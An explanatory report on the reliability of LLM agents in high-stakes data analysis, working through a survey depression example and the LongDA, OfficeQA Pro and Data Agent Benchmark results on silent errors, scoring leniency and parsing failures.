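# The reliability of LLM agents in high-stakes data and document analysis

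## What does an analytical agent do, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. On its own, it can answer a question about national statistics only from what it learned in training. An LLM agent can look up the information by running the model in a loop. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a search or a piece of code to run, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it has an answer or reaches a limit on steps.

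Organisations already use such agents on their own data. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, mention Uber's QueryGPT, which handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and an agent inside OpenAI that thousands of employees use to query 70,000 datasets. Many of the questions people bring to these systems are analytical queries, meaning that somebody has to compute the answer from data or documents because no page states it. Examples include finding a disease rate from a national survey or a spending trend from government accounts. A wrong answer to such a question is hard to spot because it takes the same form as a right one, such as a percentage with one decimal place.

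### The loop and its tools

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's loop into three repeating steps: plan, act and observe. The model plans, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness also supplies the tools, instructions and limits, so any measurement of an agent measures the model and harness together.

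Agents analyze data and documents mainly with four tools. Document search finds passages that contain a given word or resemble a given phrase. Page reading returns a chosen page or range of lines in full. A database query, usually written in SQL, retrieves rows from a database. Code execution runs a program, usually in Python, and returns whatever it prints.

Search matters because the documentation that explains what the data mean (codebooks, technical reports and definitions) can be enormous. In *LongDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built test questions from 17 US national surveys, and the documentation behind a question averaged 263,000 tokens, or word pieces, about the length of two novels. They also published a trace of GPT-5 working out adult obesity rates. The agent found the body mass index in one codebook, then searched an overview of the physical examinations for "weight" to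 find out how to weight the respondents, and got no match. It then tried the demographics codebook, found two candidate weights and picked the correct one. A fixed script would have stopped at the failed search or carried on without weights.

### One question, six stages

Suppose a health department asks an agent what share of US adults have depression, by sex. The data are in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for which the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) interviews a sample of the population and examines most of them in mobile centres. The agent has to interpret the question, find the right variables and survey weight, select the population, write and run the code, and report the result. It can make a mistake at each step and still report a believable percentage.

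The agent first has to interpret the question, which leaves a lot open. Real requests are often underspecified or ambiguous, as Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentGym2*. The department needs a target quantity (statisticians call this the estimand), which is the exact quantity for its decision, with the population, period, unit and comparison all fixed. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, the official report on these data, count people as depressed if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a screening questionnaire of nine questions about the past two weeks, each worth 0 to 3 points. A looser definition gives a very different number. *Symptoms of Anxiety and Depression Among Adults* (2024), which uses another national survey and an eight-question version of the questionnaire, puts the share of adults with any symptoms of depression at 21.4%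 in 2022.

The age range is easier to get wrong. Brody and Hughes report 16.0% for females and 10.1% for males, but those figures cover everyone aged 12 and over, and the department asked about people aged 20 and over. Teenagers had above-average rates in both sexes, so the figures for the older group must be lower. An agent that returns 16.0% and 10.1% has chosen the wrong population before writing any code.

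Next the agent has to find the variables and the survey weight, which is the number of people in the population that one respondent represents. NHANES has one weight for people who gave an interview and another for people who also came to the examination. The depression items need the examination weight. According to CDC's codebook for 2021–2023, participants answered them at the examination centre, and CDC's *Weighting* guide requires the examination weight for any questionnaire answered there. An agent could mistakenly choose the interview weight because it seems the natural one for a questionnaire. The choice matters because 3,073 of the 11,933 people in CDC's demographics file gave an interview but had no examination. An earlier edition of CDC's depression codebook named the correct weight, but the 2021–2023 edition refers the reader to general guidelines, so the agent has to combine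 information from two documents.

An example in CDC's guide shows how much a weighting mistake can change a result, though the mistake there is leaving the weights out rather than choosing the wrong one. In the 2015–2016 data, the estimated share of adults with hypertension was 32.1% with proper weighting and 35.9% without it. For Hispanic adults, the estimates were 23.1% and 33.4%. Someone who read "35.9%" in a report would have no reason to find it odd. The gap for depression in 2021–2023 could well be smaller, because that cycle no longer deliberately oversampled by race and income, but it did oversample by age, and depression varies with age.

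Selecting the population takes more than applying the age limit. The depression file has 6,337 rows, all for people aged 18 and over, but on each of the nine questions more than 800 of those rows are blank. Under CDC's codebook, only people with complete responses get a total score, so the agent has to exclude the rest. By default, pandas, the standard Python library for tables, adds up a row of blanks to zero, which is also a valid score meaning no symptoms. Keeping those people in would lower every rate by about an eighth. Before weighting, a true rate of 12% would come out near 10.5%.

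The code is short. It adds up the weights of the people in a group who score 10 or more, divides by the total weight of the group and multiplies by 100. The likely mistake is in the scoring. The file records a refusal as 7 and "don't know" as 9, and code that adds the columns as they stand will count these as points. A single "don't know" then gives a respondent 9 points, one short of counting as depressed. Across the nine questions there are 74 such entries among roughly 5,500 people who answered, so the mistake can add at most about 1.3 percentage points before weighting, which is too little for a reader to notice.

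Running the code catches some errors. If the agent misspells a column name, the harness passes back an error message and the agent corrects the spelling. But a program that runs properly on the wrong input produces no error message. For example, harnesses often shorten long outputs to save space. The one that Ma and colleagues built cuts any large result to 10,000 characters and saves the complete version to a file. If an agent carried on from the shortened copy, it would compute an ordinary-looking percentage that covered only the respondents listed first.

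An agent can compute a result correctly and still report it wrongly. The file codes men as 1 and women as 2. If the agent swaps the labels, it assigns each number to the wrong sex, and both numbers still look plausible. A subtler error is to report a difference between two groups when the sample cannot establish one. Among people aged 20 to 39, Brody and Hughes found depression in 19.0% of women and 14.3% of men, but the gap was not statistically significant. If the agent reports those two figures without a margin of error, the department may act on the gap.

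All of these are silent errors, meaning wrong answers in the proper form with no failure message or warning, and they are not rare. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its standard setting in their own harness, 91% of its answers had the required format and 69% were within 5% of the published figure, so about 22% of the questions got a well-formed wrong answer.

### When the stakes are high

Whether a silent error matters depends on how the result is used. A mistake in the depression figures does little harm on a background slide, and a later edition can correct it. But if the department uses the figures to divide a three-year clinic budget, the mistake sends money and staff to the wrong places, and hiring and leases are hard to undo.

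It also matters whether anyone would discover the error in time. Reid and colleagues point out that machines can check programs and that programming errors surface quickly, whereas someone qualified has to assess legal work. Survey analysis has some of both. The code either runs or crashes, but nothing that happens at a clinic will reveal that the rate was 12% and not 10.5%, so the department could spend the whole budget without finding out.

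A use is high-stakes when a wrong answer would do significant harm and people are unlikely to notice the error before the decision becomes hard to reverse. An agent's error rate can therefore be acceptable for a slide but not for a budget. Li and colleagues advise against using agents' outputs for automated decisions without human verification.

### Four properties of a reliable answer

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four properties drawn from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are. This is more precise than using "reliable" to mean "usually right", as people often do. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a more capable model is not automatically more reliable. That seems right as a warning, but the properties cannot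 be fully independent of capability, because an agent that is correct on every run is also consistent on every run.

For someone who has to act on a computed number, four properties matter most.

Accuracy is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. Researchers usually measure it by comparing each answer with a reference answer, which the test treats as correct, and allowing some tolerance.

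An agent is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it runs on the same question and data. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may use the examination weight in one run and the interview weight in the next. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since an agent that wrongly uses the interview weight every time is still consistent.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent marks a hundred answers "80% confident", about eighty of them should be correct. Such an agent can be useful even when it is often wrong, because the department can focus its checking on the low-confidence answers. A badly calibrated agent can give a wrong answer, such as the teenagers' figures, with full confidence.

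Traceability means that another person can follow a reported number back to its source. This requires provenance, a record that links the number to the source passage, the data rows and the code. In the depression example, the record would include the codebook page on where participants answered the questions, the rule for incomplete responses and the program. Without traceability, a reviewer can only redo the analysis or take it on trust, though a traceable answer can still be wrong. Traceability requires keeping more than the final number, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring an agent over its entire course of action, not only by its result.

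### Accuracy over several attempts

Two similar-looking formulas measure accuracy and consistency separately. Suppose an agent attempts one question n times and gets it right c times, and we draw k of the n attempts at random. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose those k attempts.

The probability that at least one of the k attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance of drawing only wrong attempts, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of drawing at least one right one. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is ordinary accuracy. The probability that all k attempts are right is

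pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* traces this second measure to work by Yao and colleagues in 2024. Ma and colleagues used the first, with 50 attempts at every question. Take a question that an agent gets right in 19 attempts out of 50:

| Attempts drawn (k) | At least one right (pass@k) | All right (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 14% |
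| 3 | 77% | 5% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.5% |

Every row describes the same agent, so a vendor could report a 92% success rate and a critic 0.5%, both with correct arithmetic.

These figures are for a single question, and an average over many questions can hide how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each attempt the same two questions 50 times. One always gets the first question right and the second wrong, while the other gets each question right half the time. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but the first agent's average pass^5 is also 50%, while the second agent's is 2.5%. A department could use the first agent if it learned which kind of question not to give it, but it couldn't rely on the second agent for any question.

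A high pass@5 is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. In programming, you can often run five candidate programs against a test suite and keep the one that passes. The health department has no such test. If it asks five times, it gets perhaps four different percentages, and finding out which is right would mean doing the analysis it wanted the agent to do. If it picks one at random, its chance of being right is 38%, the same as with a single attempt.

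Taking the most common answer from several attempts can help if the wrong attempts produce different numbers, because the right answer can then win with only two votes. But wrong attempts may also agree, because the same misleading codebook can lead repeated runs to choose the same interview weight. If all the wrong attempts in this example gave the same number, a majority vote of five would be right only about 27% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

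## Can agents find and read the evidence in long documents?

Before an agent can compute a rate or a total, it has to find the right variables, definitions and figures, and a mistake here carries through every later step. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers) test this step on US government material. In LongDA, the numbers are in data files explained by long documentation, while in OfficeQA Pro they are in the documents themselves, mostly in tables, and many of the pages are scans. In early 2026, the best agents correctly answered about 69% of the questions in LongDA and 48% in OfficeQA Pro. These scores are not comparable, because LongDA accepts answers up to 5% off and OfficeQA Pro normally requires an exact match.

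### Survey questions and their documentation

LongDA (Li et al., January 2026) tests agents on 505 analytical queries based on the findings of 30 official publications. These publications cover 17 national surveys from six US agencies, on subjects from obesity to public pensions. Before writing the queries, Li and colleagues checked that the public data could reproduce the published results, and they used the published numbers as reference answers. The agent gets the survey's data files and documentation but not the publication. The longest set of documentation exceeds 735,000 tokens, nearly three times the average.

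LongDA's questions are realistic, since government analysts thought the answers worth publishing, but they are more precise than what a manager would type. Each query specifies the form of the answer and, where necessary, defines its terms. The query on obesity, for example, gives the body mass index that counts as obese. The harness also lists the survey's files. LongDA therefore barely tests whether an agent can interpret a vague request. It also doesn't test whether an agent can join separate databases, which other tests cover, such as the Data Agent Benchmark by Ma and colleagues.

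The agent can read pages, run Python, and search either for an exact keyword or with a retriever, which ranks passages by the words they share with a query. It can also keep notes, reread the task, save its code and record its answers. It receives all the queries from one publication in a block and has at most 100 steps per block. Grouping the queries lets the agent work out the right survey weight once and reuse it, as an analyst would, but a wrong weight can also make a whole block of answers wrong, such as those to the nine queries on obesity.

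Li and colleagues report coverage, the share of queries with an answer in the required form, and the match rate, the share with an answer close enough to the published one. More than half of the queries ask for a list, such as the rates for three age groups, and one wrong number makes the whole list wrong. The last column below shows the share of well-formed answers that were wrong, calculated by subtracting the match rate from coverage and dividing the result by coverage.

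| Model | Coverage | Match rate | Well-formed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 94.7% | 68.9% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 69.2% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.3% | 53.0% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 61.6% | 47.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 40.8% | 41% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.5% | 28.3% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 19.2% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 12.2% | 74% |

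The other three models had match rates between 22% and 27%. All of these models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

The last column matters more than the match rate to someone who receives an answer, because it shows how often an answer is a silent error. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better than GPT-5 on this measure, but it answered far fewer queries. Its lower error rate may only mean that it failed to answer the harder ones.

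### Search and reasoning

GPT-5 got its results with little reading. Over the 30 blocks, it ran 1,704 keyword searches and used the page reader 46 times, while DeepSeek-V3.2 ran 207 searches and used it 146 times. GPT-5 also combined many searches in one piece of code, so it averaged 5.5 steps per block, compared with 66.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Li and colleagues attribute some of this to what GPT-5 had learned about these surveys in training. In the trace they published, it searched for "BMXBMI", the code name of the body mass index variable, before opening any codebook. Having learned the variable names helps with a famous public survey, but it would not help with a hospital's own database, whose column names never appeared in the model's training data.

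To see how much the keyword search contributed, the researchers removed it from GPT-5's tools, leaving the page reader and the retriever. The match rate fell from 69.2% to 58.3%, and coverage fell from 91.1% to 80.2%. Because both fell by 10.9 points, the share of all queries with a well-formed wrong answer stayed at 21.9%. The agent left more queries unanswered but did not make more silent errors, which is the better way for an agent to fail. This result covers only one model and one tool. Removing the retriever from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder changed their match rates by two points or less.

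More reasoning didn't make the agents more accurate. GPT-5 returned about 18 more well-formed answers at its high setting than at its standard setting, but no more correct ones, so silent errors rose from about 22% of all queries to 26%. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues conclude that the hard part of LongDA is finding information in long documents, and they suspect that cautious reasoning mostly leads to unnecessary tool calls.

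That fits their results, but two pairs of models are weak evidence, and they didn't run the obvious test of giving an agent the right passages and measuring the improvement. Length also explains only part of the difficulty. Models did somewhat worse on surveys with longer documentation, but did fairly well on the National Survey on Drug Use and Health despite its enormous documentation. This is probably because its data files include many ready-made variables, so an agent that finds the right one has little left to compute.

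### Survey weights and the scoring tolerance

Surveys usually sample some groups more heavily than others, and survey weights correct for this. Suppose a survey questions 1,000 people in each of two groups and finds a disease in 20% of the first and 10% of the second. The unweighted rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. But if the second group is three times as large in the population, each of its respondents represents three times as many people. As in the depression example, the weighted rate is the total weight of the people with the disease divided by the total weight of everyone. With weights of 1 and 3, this gives 100 × (200 × 1 + 100 × 3) / (1,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 3), which is 12.5%. With weights of 1 and 1.2, it gives about 14.5%. The error from leaving out the weights therefore depends on how unequal they are and how much the groups' rates differ, and there is no error if the rates are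 the same.

Li and colleagues count an answer as correct if it differs from the published number by no more than

max(5% of the published number, 1)

Five percent of a published rate of 12.5% is about 0.6 percentage points, so the allowance is the fixed minimum of 1 point. An agent that left out the weights would answer 15%, which is 2.5 points off and counts as wrong. If the published rate were 14.5%, the allowance would still be 1 point, but the same unweighted answer would be half a point off and count as correct. So a correct answer on LongDA doesn't prove that the agent used the weights, and a reviewer has to look at the code to find out.

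The minimum tolerance of 1 percentage point makes the scoring lenient for small percentages. It applies to every rate below 20%, and the smaller the rate, the larger the relative error it allows. If the published rate is 2%, any answer from 1% to 3% counts as correct. A health department that planned for 3% would provide 50% more treatment than it needed.

The minimum is also the same whatever the unit. One query asks for the total revenue of the state governments in trillions of dollars, and another asks for their liquor store revenue, among other items, in billions. As written, the formula allows an answer to the first to be wrong by a trillion dollars. Li and colleagues included the minimum to avoid penalising small numbers too heavily. They also tried other values for the 5% and found that the ranking of the models held. That makes the comparison between models more trustworthy, but a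 department still can't tell from it whether an accepted answer is close enough for its budget.

LongDA also has no queries about standard errors or confidence intervals, which express how much an estimate could vary from one sample to another. To calculate them for a national survey, an analyst has to account for how the survey grouped and selected its respondents, as well as applying the weights. An agent could answer every query in LongDA correctly and still treat the gap in depression between young women and young men as established, without checking whether sampling variation could explain it.

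LongDA also uses only one year of each survey, so it doesn't test whether agents can handle changes in definitions and variable names between editions.

### A century of Treasury tables

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, and it makes changes over time a central difficulty. Researchers at Databricks, a company that sells data software, published it in March 2026. The Bulletin appeared monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Its 89,000 pages contain more than 26 million numbers, and the issues before 1996 are scans of printed pages.

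The questions require both searching and calculation. One involves fitting a straight-line trend to individual income tax receipts for fiscal years 1929 to 1942. About a fifth also require a value from the internet, such as an old exchange rate.

The team took unusual care in checking the reference answers. A second annotator answered each question from the same pages, and a third stepped in if the first two disagreed. Reviewers then looked at questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers. They rewrote ambiguous questions and corrected the reference answer if an agent turned out to be right.

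Scores on OfficeQA Pro are low partly because its questions were selected to be hard. After removing the questions that models could answer from memory, the team had 246 left. It moved the 113 that both of the best agents at the time answered correctly into an easier set. The other 133 became OfficeQA Pro, so at least one of those two agents had failed each question in it. An agent that scores 48% on these questions would not necessarily fail half of an analyst's ordinary questions. The questions are also hard for people, since the study's human annotators were slower and less accurate than the agents.

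The standard scoring allows no error, so if the answer is 543 million, 543.1 million is wrong. A 5% tolerance can make a model look as though it read the Bulletin when it only remembered roughly how large the numbers were. In another test in the same paper, three models had to answer without documents or internet access. Each got under 3% exactly right, but 17% to 24% of their answers were within 5% of the correct value.

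### Finding the page and reading it

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also ran the test that is missing from LongDA. They gave agents either the whole collection or only the pages needed for the question, and either as the original PDF files or as parsed text, meaning that software had already converted the pages into text and tables. These are the shares of exactly correct answers:

| Model, in its developer's own harness | Whole collection, PDF | Whole collection, parsed | Right pages, PDF | Right pages, parsed |
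|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

On *OfficeQA Pro*, agents answered an average of 34% of questions correctly when given the whole collection as PDFs. Giving them parsed text raised this to 47%, giving them the right pages raised it to 52%, and doing both raised it to 60%. Problems with finding and reading the evidence therefore explain a little over a third of the wrong answers. Most of the remaining errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula. This only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion about LongDA, where finding information seemed to be nearly the whole problem. The difference may come from the questions, because 62% of those in *OfficeQA Pro* need more than basic arithmetic.

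The choice of parsing software also mattered a lot. In the team's own harness, three models averaged 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with the open-source Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io's parser. Databricks has an obvious interest in that result, but its selection of questions probably worked against its parser, because it removed as too easy the questions that two agents had answered from that parser's output.

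### The second version and the latest scores

Once a benchmark is public, developers can tune their agents to it, so scores may rise without the agents improving on other documents. For that reason, Databricks released a second benchmark in August 2026, with 90 questions on about 120,000 pages of federal accounts from 1793 to 2024. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, each question needs evidence from an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two in the first version. For the new version, an AI agent drafted questions from a randomly chosen period, topic and method. Other agents then tried to solve them, and people reviewed the remaining questions.

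Databricks gives two averages for agents in their developers' own harnesses, and neither represents AI agents in general. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37.5%. A different group of five models, which Databricks used for its main comparison, averaged 26.0%. That group included at least one much weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 15.6%.

The choice of average also affects how much Databricks' own product appears to help. Genie, an agent the company sells, raised the four-model average by 15.3 points to 52.8%, a relative gain of 41%. It raised the five-model average by 24.0 points, or 92%, the figure Databricks puts at the top of its announcement.

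Databricks built the benchmark and also sells Genie, the product that did best in its comparison of harnesses. The best Genie configuration scored 60%. The highest score overall, 63.3%, came from the winner of an earlier Databricks competition between 11 academic teams on the same questions. The difference between the two scores is three questions out of 90.

Genie also works from parsed documents. In the March study, parsed text alone raised scores by 6 to 20 points, so a good part of Genie's advantage may come from the parsing. An organisation could get that part with any agent by parsing its documents beforehand, and could also save money. Fable 5 in its usual harness kept trying to parse the files itself and cost an average of $37.36 per attempt, about nine times as much as in Genie, though Databricks excludes the initial cost of parsing from this comparison.

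Scores on the first benchmark have risen since March, but it is hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), a customer story from May, reports that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass 50%. Two agents had already done so in March with parsed text, so the claim must refer to the original PDFs. It also reports that GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 scored 36.1%, as it did in March, GPT-5.5 would score about 65%, well above the 50% that OpenAI reports. The 46% and 50% figures probably come from different set-ups.

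Agentpedia, a secondary source, attributes a higher figure, 57.9% for Claude Fable 5, to a vision-based evaluation by Databricks. This set-up also differs from the March study, in which no agent read the PDFs with the model's own vision. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Fable 5 twice, so 57.9% is unlikely to be the limit of what current models can do. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the latest version to 9 November 2026.

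Scores reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different questions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the name OfficeQA Pro for a set of 100 questions, half of them labeled "easy", but the original OfficeQA Pro excludes the easy questions. An agent would presumably score higher on the mixed set. Developers report many of these scores themselves, which is another reason for caution.

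### Misread tables

According to the paper on the first benchmark, parsing errors caused a failure rate of 40% to 50% for agents that worked from the original PDFs. This is probably a share of wrong answers, not of all questions, since giving agents parsed text raised accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The errors include misread digits, garbled text and columns misaligned with their headings.

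Slipped columns are particularly bad because the agent reads a real number from the page but matches it to the wrong column heading. In a Treasury table on who owns the government's debt, for example, the holdings of commercial banks are a few columns away from those of life insurers. If one cell goes missing, every figure after it in that row can shift to the wrong owner.

Good parsers make such mistakes too. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues show a table of monthly federal spending from the February 1950 Bulletin in which Databricks' parser got two months wrong, July 1941 and May 1942. An agent that added up the months of 1942 would get the wrong total, but its code would run without an error. The agent could notice the mistake only by comparing its sum with a total printed elsewhere.

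Models do worse on old documents than on newer ones. When given the right PDF pages directly, GPT-5.4 did about 15% worse on documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on later ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did about 5% worse. In the OpenAI story, Arnav Singhvi of Databricks describes GPT-5.5 as a large step forward on old scans, which is plausible, but the story doesn't include a separate score for old scans.

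Agents also struggle to read exact values from dense line charts, and the parsed text used in the March study left out the figures altogether. Only about 3% of the questions in the first version depend on a chart, so this barely affects the overall scores, but it would matter to an organisation that publishes its results mainly as graphs.

### Superseded figures

An agent can read a figure correctly and still use an outdated one, because governments revise their statistics. The September 2013 Bulletin gives US liabilities to foreigners for March, May and June of that year, and the December issue gives different values for the same months. Both issues are official and look equally authoritative. Agents often stop at the first plausible figure they find, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that they do so even when instructed to use the most recent one.

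One of the example questions from Databricks shows what this does to an answer. It asks for the average yearly increase in Medicare spending over the fiscal years 1990 to 1994, using a straight line that the agent fits to the five annual figures. Each annual statement also has a column for the year before, with revised numbers. The 1990 figure should therefore come from the 1991 statement, and an agent that opens the 1990 statement finds the superseded one. With the five figures written as y₁ to y₅, the slope of the fitted line is

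slope = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) / 10

If the first published figure for 1990 were $500 million too low, an agent that used it would report a yearly increase $100 million too high. The benchmark requires the answer in millions to two decimal places, so even a tiny revision to the 1990 figure would make an answer based on the original figure wrong.

The formula does not use y₃, the 1992 figure, so an agent could take a superseded figure for that year and still get full marks. As with the forgotten survey weights, a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent used the right evidence.

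A fair objection is that the question's wording, "the reported annual Medicare outlay figures", doesn't mention revisions. Unless the agent's other instructions contain the rule on revisions, it could defensibly use the figure the Treasury first reported. The right choice also depends on the purpose. Someone studying how spending grew needs the latest revision, while someone investigating what officials knew in 1990 needs the original. People who ask an agent such questions should say which they want.

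Telling an agent to use the latest revision of a figure may not be enough to make it find that revision. *Muted Distillation* (2026) includes the instructions for an agent that works on the Treasury Bulletins. They tell it to use the latest revision unless the question names a date or document, and not to rely on the first matching value. They also recommend narrow searches, such as a search of the 1954 issues only. This is sensible for a collection of this size, but a search confined to 1954 will miss a correction that the Treasury printed in 1955.

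According to the March study, agents that are forced to check for revisions tend to search repeatedly until they fill their context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). They lose track of results they had already confirmed and, when they run out of steps, use approximations instead.

### Changed conventions and the wrong scope

Names, units and categories in the federal accounts changed over two centuries, and so did the meaning of "a year". In the mid-nineteenth century the accounts moved from calendar years to fiscal years, which are twelve-month accounting periods that need not begin in January. In the Treasury Bulletin, a customs table from March 1941 is in thousands of dollars, while a table of government debt from March 1980 is in millions. An agent that overlooks a change of unit will be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which most readers would notice. Mistaking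 a fiscal year for a calendar year is harder to catch, because the result may be only a few per cent off.

The oldest pages have their own conventions. One question in the second version is how much John Jay, the first Chief Justice, earned in the second half of 1793. The page lists four payments to him and uses "do." for "ditto" where an entry repeats the one above. The agent has to work out that these lines refer to Jay, then add only the payments from July and November. Adding all four gives the wrong answer, even if the arithmetic is correct.

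Databricks lists mistakes about which bodies or categories a number covers among the main failures on the second version. Models made a similar error in the March study when they had to answer without documents. Asked about a federal debt ratio, they used figures from a different government office and the wrong definition of debt, and their answers were off by about 0.5%. Exact-match scoring rejects such answers, but scoring with a 5% tolerance would accept them.

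The risk of error grows with the number of figures an answer needs. The hardest of Databricks' example questions requires a forecast from the combined spending of three departments and two agencies over eight years. That is 40 annual totals, and the agent has to build each one from smaller accounts. If it had a 99% chance of getting each total right, and the errors were independent, it would get all 40 right only about 67% of the time. At 95% per total, this would fall to 13%. Real errors tend to come in groups, since one misunderstood convention can spoil several years' totals, so the true chance of getting all 40 right is probably somewhat higher.

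## Can agents combine data from several databases and files?

Unlike the federal accounts, which come from one publisher, a company's data may be split among separate databases for customers, orders and support calls, each with its own names for the same things. An agent has to match up the records before it can compute anything. In March 2026, the best agent on a benchmark built to test this was right 38% of the time. By September, a vendor reported 95% on the same benchmark. Much of that rise is probably real, but the 95% is the vendor's own figure for a system that outsiders can't run.

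### Questions from company data

The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) is by Ma and colleagues, some of whom work at Hasura, which sells a data agent called PromptQL. Hasura's staff interviewed corporate customers in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and collected questions people had asked their agents. The researchers then grouped the questions by what made them hard.

DAB covers only the part of the customers' work that a script can mark. It leaves out open-ended questions, such as what a company should do to improve its support process, because they have no single correct answer. It also excludes questions that need live data from outside services, because the answers would change from one run to the next.

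The customers' data was confidential, so the researchers used 12 public datasets on subjects such as books, shares, patents and cancer, and wrote or adapted 54 queries about them. They split each dataset across at least two databases and damaged it to imitate faults that the customers had described. The reference answers come from the data before it was damaged. The resulting queries have four kinds of difficulty, and most have more than one.

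All 54 queries need data from several databases, which may use different query languages. The stock market data alone has 2,754 tables, one for each security.

In 26 queries, the identifiers don't match. A book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, so a join, which pairs up rows with the same identifier, finds nothing. An agent will notice an empty result, but it may miss the fault in the sales data, where a quarter of the ID fields end in stray spaces. A join on those fields matches many rows but drops others without warning, so a total comes out too low.

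In 47 queries, a value that the agent needs is embedded in text. For example, the researchers removed the columns with a book's publication details and had a language model write the values into a sentence. In 31 of these queries, a single search pattern can extract the value from every row. The other 16 require the agent to judge rows individually, such as by deciding what a news article is about.

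Finally, 30 queries require domain knowledge. For example, measuring how much a share price fluctuates requires adjusted closing prices, which account for splits and dividends. After a two-for-one split, the raw price halves overnight, so an agent that used raw prices would report a crash even though investors had lost nothing.

### Accuracy in March 2026

Ma and colleagues ran five models 50 times on each query, 13,500 attempts in all, for about $3,150.

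| Model | Right on one attempt (pass@1) | Right at least once in 50 (pass@50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 69% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9% | 40% |

The gap between the columns means that agents could often answer a query, but not reliably. No agent answered any of the three patent queries, despite 750 attempts in total.

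Higher cost and more tool calls didn't reliably improve accuracy. Kimi-K2 cost about 19 times as much as GPT-5-mini and was less accurate. On the hardest queries, agents sometimes made more than 50 tool calls over more than ten minutes, and accuracy stayed near zero. Exploring the data first helped up to a point. The two most accurate agents used about a fifth of their tool calls to explore the tables, while Gemini-2.5-Flash used a tenth and Kimi-K2 nearly a quarter.

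DAB's scoring is also lenient. A script checks whether the reference answer appears in the agent's text and ignores the rest. If the right decade is the 2020s, an agent that answers "the 2010s or the 2020s" passes. The true accuracy may therefore be lower than these figures.

### What went wrong

To find out why agents failed, three of the researchers read 30 failed attempts, all on the book data, and agreed on a set of failure types. They then sampled up to five attempts with wrong answers per query for each agent, 1,147 in total, and had GPT-5 classify them. GPT-5 attributed 45% to faulty implementation, meaning the agent had a sound plan and the right data but carried out the plan wrongly. It attributed 40% to a wrong plan and 15% to choosing the wrong data.

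These percentages depend on GPT-5's classifications, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often those matched a person's. The distinction between a wrong plan and a faulty implementation is especially unclear. Their example of a wrong plan is an agent that averaged the ratings of books when it should have averaged reviews. But their instructions to GPT-5 list almost the same mistake, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records, as a faulty implementation. The finding that 85% of wrong answers came from the computation and 15% from the choice of data is probably more reliable than the split within the 85%.

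The averaging mistake came from GPT-5-mini, on a query about which decade of publication has the highest average rating. The agent found the average rating of each book and then averaged those averages within each decade. With n reviews and an average rating of r for each book, the two methods are

average over reviews = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

average over books = (r₁ + r₂ + …) / number of books

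Suppose the 1990s had only two books, one with 90 reviews averaging 4.0 and one with 10 reviews averaging 5.0. The average over reviews is 4.1, but the average over books is 4.5 because each book counts equally. If every book from the 2020s averages 4.3, averaging over books instead of reviews would put the 1990s ahead of the 2020s. The agent's choice is defensible, since the query is ambiguous about whether reviews or books should count equally.

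GPT-5.2 failed on the same query for a different reason. It had to extract each book's publication year from a sentence of details, so it searched for any four digits starting with 19 or 20 and took the smallest match. One book's details included its publication year, 2004, and an ISBN containing the digits 1932. Because 1932 is smaller, the rule puts the book in the 1930s.

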